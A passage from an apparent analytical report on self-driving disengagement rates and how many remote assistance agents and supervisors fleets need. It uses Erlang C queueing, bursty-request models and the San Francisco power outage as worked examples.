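The calculation also assumes that the logarithms of companies' true rates follow a bell curve, that each rate is constant, that all companies count the same events and that the fifth company is exchangeable with the other four. Four rates are too few to test whether the bell curve fits, but other companies' reports give good reason to doubt that the fifth is exchangeable. Apple, Aurora and Lyft each reported more than 8 disengagements per 1,000 miles in 2019, well above the upper limit. Goodall cites another company that had 625 disengagements in 1,505 kilometers, or about 670 per 1,000 miles.

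A broader class would include such companies but make the prediction less precise. Adding the 2019 rates of Apple, Aurora, Lyft and Baidu to the original four gives an interval of 0.0015 to 480. This exaggerates the spread, because the added companies stood out for very high or low rates. Still, a newcomer that can't show it belongs with the original four should not rely on the interval based on those four alone.

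### Adding a short trial

Suppose the fifth company's cars have 8 disengagements in a trial of 10,000 miles. The trial alone gives a rate of 0.8 per 1,000 miles, with an interval of 0.35 to 1.58. To combine the trial with the group's data, an analyst can use the fifth-company prediction as a prior and update it with the trial's disengagements and mileage.

The table shows the median of the combined estimate and its 95% range for trials of different lengths, all per 1,000 miles:

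| Trial | Trial alone | Combined with the group |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.19 (0.009–4) |
| 2 events in 2,500 miles | 0.80 (0.10–2.89) | 0.42 (0.10–1.56) |
| 8 events in 10,000 miles | 0.80 (0.35–1.58) | 0.66 (0.29–1.28) |
| 80 events in 100,000 miles | 0.80 (0.63–1.00) | 0.78 (0.62–0.97) |

A rough rule shows how fast the estimate moves. On the logarithmic scale, the weight on the company's own data is about

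n ÷ (n + 1/v),

where n is its number of events and v is the variance of the prediction, here 0.96² ≈ 0.93. Since 1/v is about 1.1, the four companies' combined 4.3 million miles count for about as much as one disengagement in the new company's trial. The group is most useful for planning the trial and for interpreting its first few events. After that, the company learns more from driving its own cars.

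### Miles, hours, trips and decisions

A ranking of two systems can change with the unit of exposure. Goodall converted the 2018 disengagement rates to hours by assuming the national average speed of 45 kilometers per hour (28 miles per hour). This gave one disengagement every 397 hours for Waymo and one every 185 for Cruise. But Goodall notes that the average speed on San Francisco's main streets, where Cruise tested, was about 22 kilometers per hour. At that speed, Cruise had one every 379 hours, close to Waymo's figure. Waymo tested on slower roads too, so nobody can tell from these data which company did better per hour.

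Two invented systems, a taxi and a truck, show how much the choice can matter. The taxi averages 12 miles per hour on 3-mile trips, and its software makes a new plan 10 times a second. The truck averages 60 miles per hour on 200-mile trips, and its software makes a new plan 50 times a second.

| Overrides | City taxi | Freeway truck | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per 1,000 miles | 0.2 | 0.1 | Truck |
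| Per 1,000 hours | 2.4 | 6 | Taxi |
| Per 1,000 trips | 0.6 | 20 | Taxi |
| Per million plans | 0.067 | 0.033 | Truck |

Rates per hour are best suited to planning staffing, and rates per trip to estimating how many passengers will be affected. Rates per decision are useful for testing one piece of software but poor for comparing companies, since a developer could halve its rate just by making the software plan twice as often.

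Converting a driving rate into a flight rate is much harder to justify. Suppose someone applies the central rate of 0.19 overrides per 1,000 miles to a drone that cruises at 31 miles per hour, as Skyward's did. If overrides are as frequent per mile in the air as on the road, the drone will need about 6 per 1,000 flight hours. If they are as frequent per hour as in the invented taxi, it will need 2.3. If they are as frequent per trip and a flight lasts 40 minutes, it will need about 0.9.

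The driving records give no reason to prefer any of these assumptions. A drone encounters fewer pedestrians than a taxi, but it must handle wind and lost links, and it can't pull over. It would be better to take the rate of lost links from flight records for similar aircraft and networks, and to measure overrides of the software in a flight trial.

### From a rate to a number of people

The load is the average number of requests in progress, which equals the number of requests per hour multiplied by the hours each one takes. Suppose 1,000 driverless taxis average 12 miles per hour and each needs an answer from an agent once every 20 miles. They send 600 requests an hour, and if each request takes a minute, the load is 600 ÷ 60 = 10. Ten agents would have to work constantly to keep up, so they could never make up for time lost when few requests came in, and the queue would keep growing.

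Call centers use the Erlang C formula to work out how many more people they need. For a load a and N agents, the chance that a request has to wait is

P = W ÷ (W + the sum of aᵏ/k! for k from 0 to N − 1), where W = (aᴺ/N!) × N/(N − a).

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a constant average rate. For the invented taxis, it gives:

| Agents | Requests that have to wait | Average wait over all requests |
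|---|---|---|
| 11 | 68% | 41 seconds |
| 12 | 45% | 13 seconds |
| 15 | 10% | 1 second |
| 20 | 0.4% | Under 0.1 seconds |

Fifteen agents may be enough on an ordinary day, but staffing 15 desks around the clock takes about 60 employees working 42 hours a week.

Goodall used the same formula to estimate how many remote operators the United States would need if every car drove itself. With one request every 397 hours and five minutes per request, the estimate was 19,072 operators, including all shifts. With one request every hour, it was about 7.2 million, more than the country's 4.4 million professional drivers. Tightening the target for unanswered requests from one in a hundred to one in a billion per hour added only 6.3% to the staff. An accurate request rate therefore matters much more to a planner than the exact target.

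Cruise's remote assistance sessions in 2023 are a better guide to how often cars request help than disengagements are. Cruise's cars needed help 2–4% of the time. If the same were true of all 25.3 million cars on American roads at the busiest hour, between 500,000 and 1 million operators would be busy at once, compared with about 5,300 at Goodall's disengagement rate.

### When requests arrive together

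Even an accurate average rate can lead to bad staffing, because vehicles on the same streets often need help for the same reason. Hampshire and colleagues give the example of a fallen tree, which may stop the first car to reach it and then the cars behind it.

Suppose a power cut makes 200 of the invented taxis request help at once, while ordinary requests continue at 10 a minute. Fifteen agents can answer 15 requests a minute, so the backlog shrinks by 5 a minute and lasts 40 minutes. The last of the 200 cars waits about 13 minutes. Yet the 200 requests add only 1.4% to the day's total, so the backlog would be hard to see in the daily average.

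Groups also require more staff on ordinary days. If requests always arrive n at a time, Daw and colleagues show that the variance of the number in progress is (n + 1)/2 times the load, provided there are enough agents to answer every request immediately. To have enough agents 99% of the time, a desk then needs roughly

load + 2.33 × √(load × (n + 1)/2).

At a load of 10, this gives 18 agents for requests that arrive one at a time, 27 for groups of 9 and 34 for groups of 19, although the average number of requests is the same in all three cases. The approximation is poor when groups are large and rare. In the model Daw and colleagues studied, a group is a single car's problem sent to many workers at once, but they note that rapid bursts of separate requests may have a similar effect.

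They also found that doubling the size of the groups doubles the staff required, while doubling the number of groups requires less than twice the staff. For example, Los Angeles has about 2.1 times the annual mileage of Minneapolis but needed only 1.8 times the staff. Treating a burst as just a higher request rate therefore always leaves a desk understaffed.

The "highly bursty" case that raised New York's requirement from 103 remote workers to 122 assumed a variance four times the load. Requests arriving in groups of seven would produce that much variation. The San Francisco outage was far worse. *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes.

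Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals on the day of the outage. But according to SFCTA, the company acknowledged at a later hearing that a surge in requests had delayed both its remote assistance and its hotline for first responders. San Francisco told state regulators that 911 dispatchers had faced long waits and that automated vehicles had directly affected the fire department's response to three events. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents might have had to free them in a particular order. In such an emergency, each request can take longer to resolve just as the number of requests jumps.

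Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. But hiring enough agents for a blackout would leave most of them idle on other days. In the invented example, doubling the staff to 30 would cut the 40-minute backlog to 10 minutes. Cars that could handle dark signals without asking for help would prevent most of the backlog. Waymo paused its service during the outage and has since started giving its cars information about power cuts so that they hesitate less.

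Planners should assume a higher request rate per car in an emergency, as well as more cars, as Goodall's two stress tests show. The 2020 study added a million cars to the night shift's busiest hour but kept the usual request rate for each car. More than half the requests had to wait, but the average wait was only 8 seconds. In *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, Goodall (2024) considered a lockdown in which every moving car might need a remote driver at once. Boston alone would have 147,000 such cars, nearly eight times the 19,072 operators in the whole country, and fewer than a third of the operators would be on duty.

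### How many vehicles one person can oversee

If a vehicle needs a person for a fixed share of the time, the most vehicles one person can oversee is 1 divided by that share. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) assumes that a supervisor spends 60 seconds on each freeway merge, or 5.55% of a trip. At that rate, one supervisor could cover 18 vehicles on freeways. Only about a third of all miles are driven on freeways, so the limit for vehicles in general rises to 52.

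Both limits assume the tasks follow one another without gaps or delays. If the 18 vehicles merge at random times, two or more will need the supervisor at once about 26% of the time. A merging car can't wait long, so the safe number is well below 18 unless several supervisors share a larger fleet or the cars can delay their merges.

Waymo had about 43 vehicles per agent on duty in February 2026, but its agents answer questions and do not watch the cars. The ratio therefore doesn't show how many vehicles one person could monitor continuously.

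People supervising aircraft or other robots may become overloaded before they reach the calculated limit. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations, cites field studies in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds but repeatedly exceeded a threshold for excessive workload. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), online participants monitored several drones. Their median workload scores were 66 and 72.5 out of 100 in the simpler scenarios, and 84.5 and 86 when several events happened at once. At least one drone also responded incorrectly in the harder scenarios, so simultaneous events may not explain the whole difference.

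Under current US rules for small drones, a person needs a waiver to pilot more than one aircraft at a time. An operator without a waiver therefore needs at least as many pilots as it has drones in the air, even if the drones rarely need overriding and each pilot could handle several.
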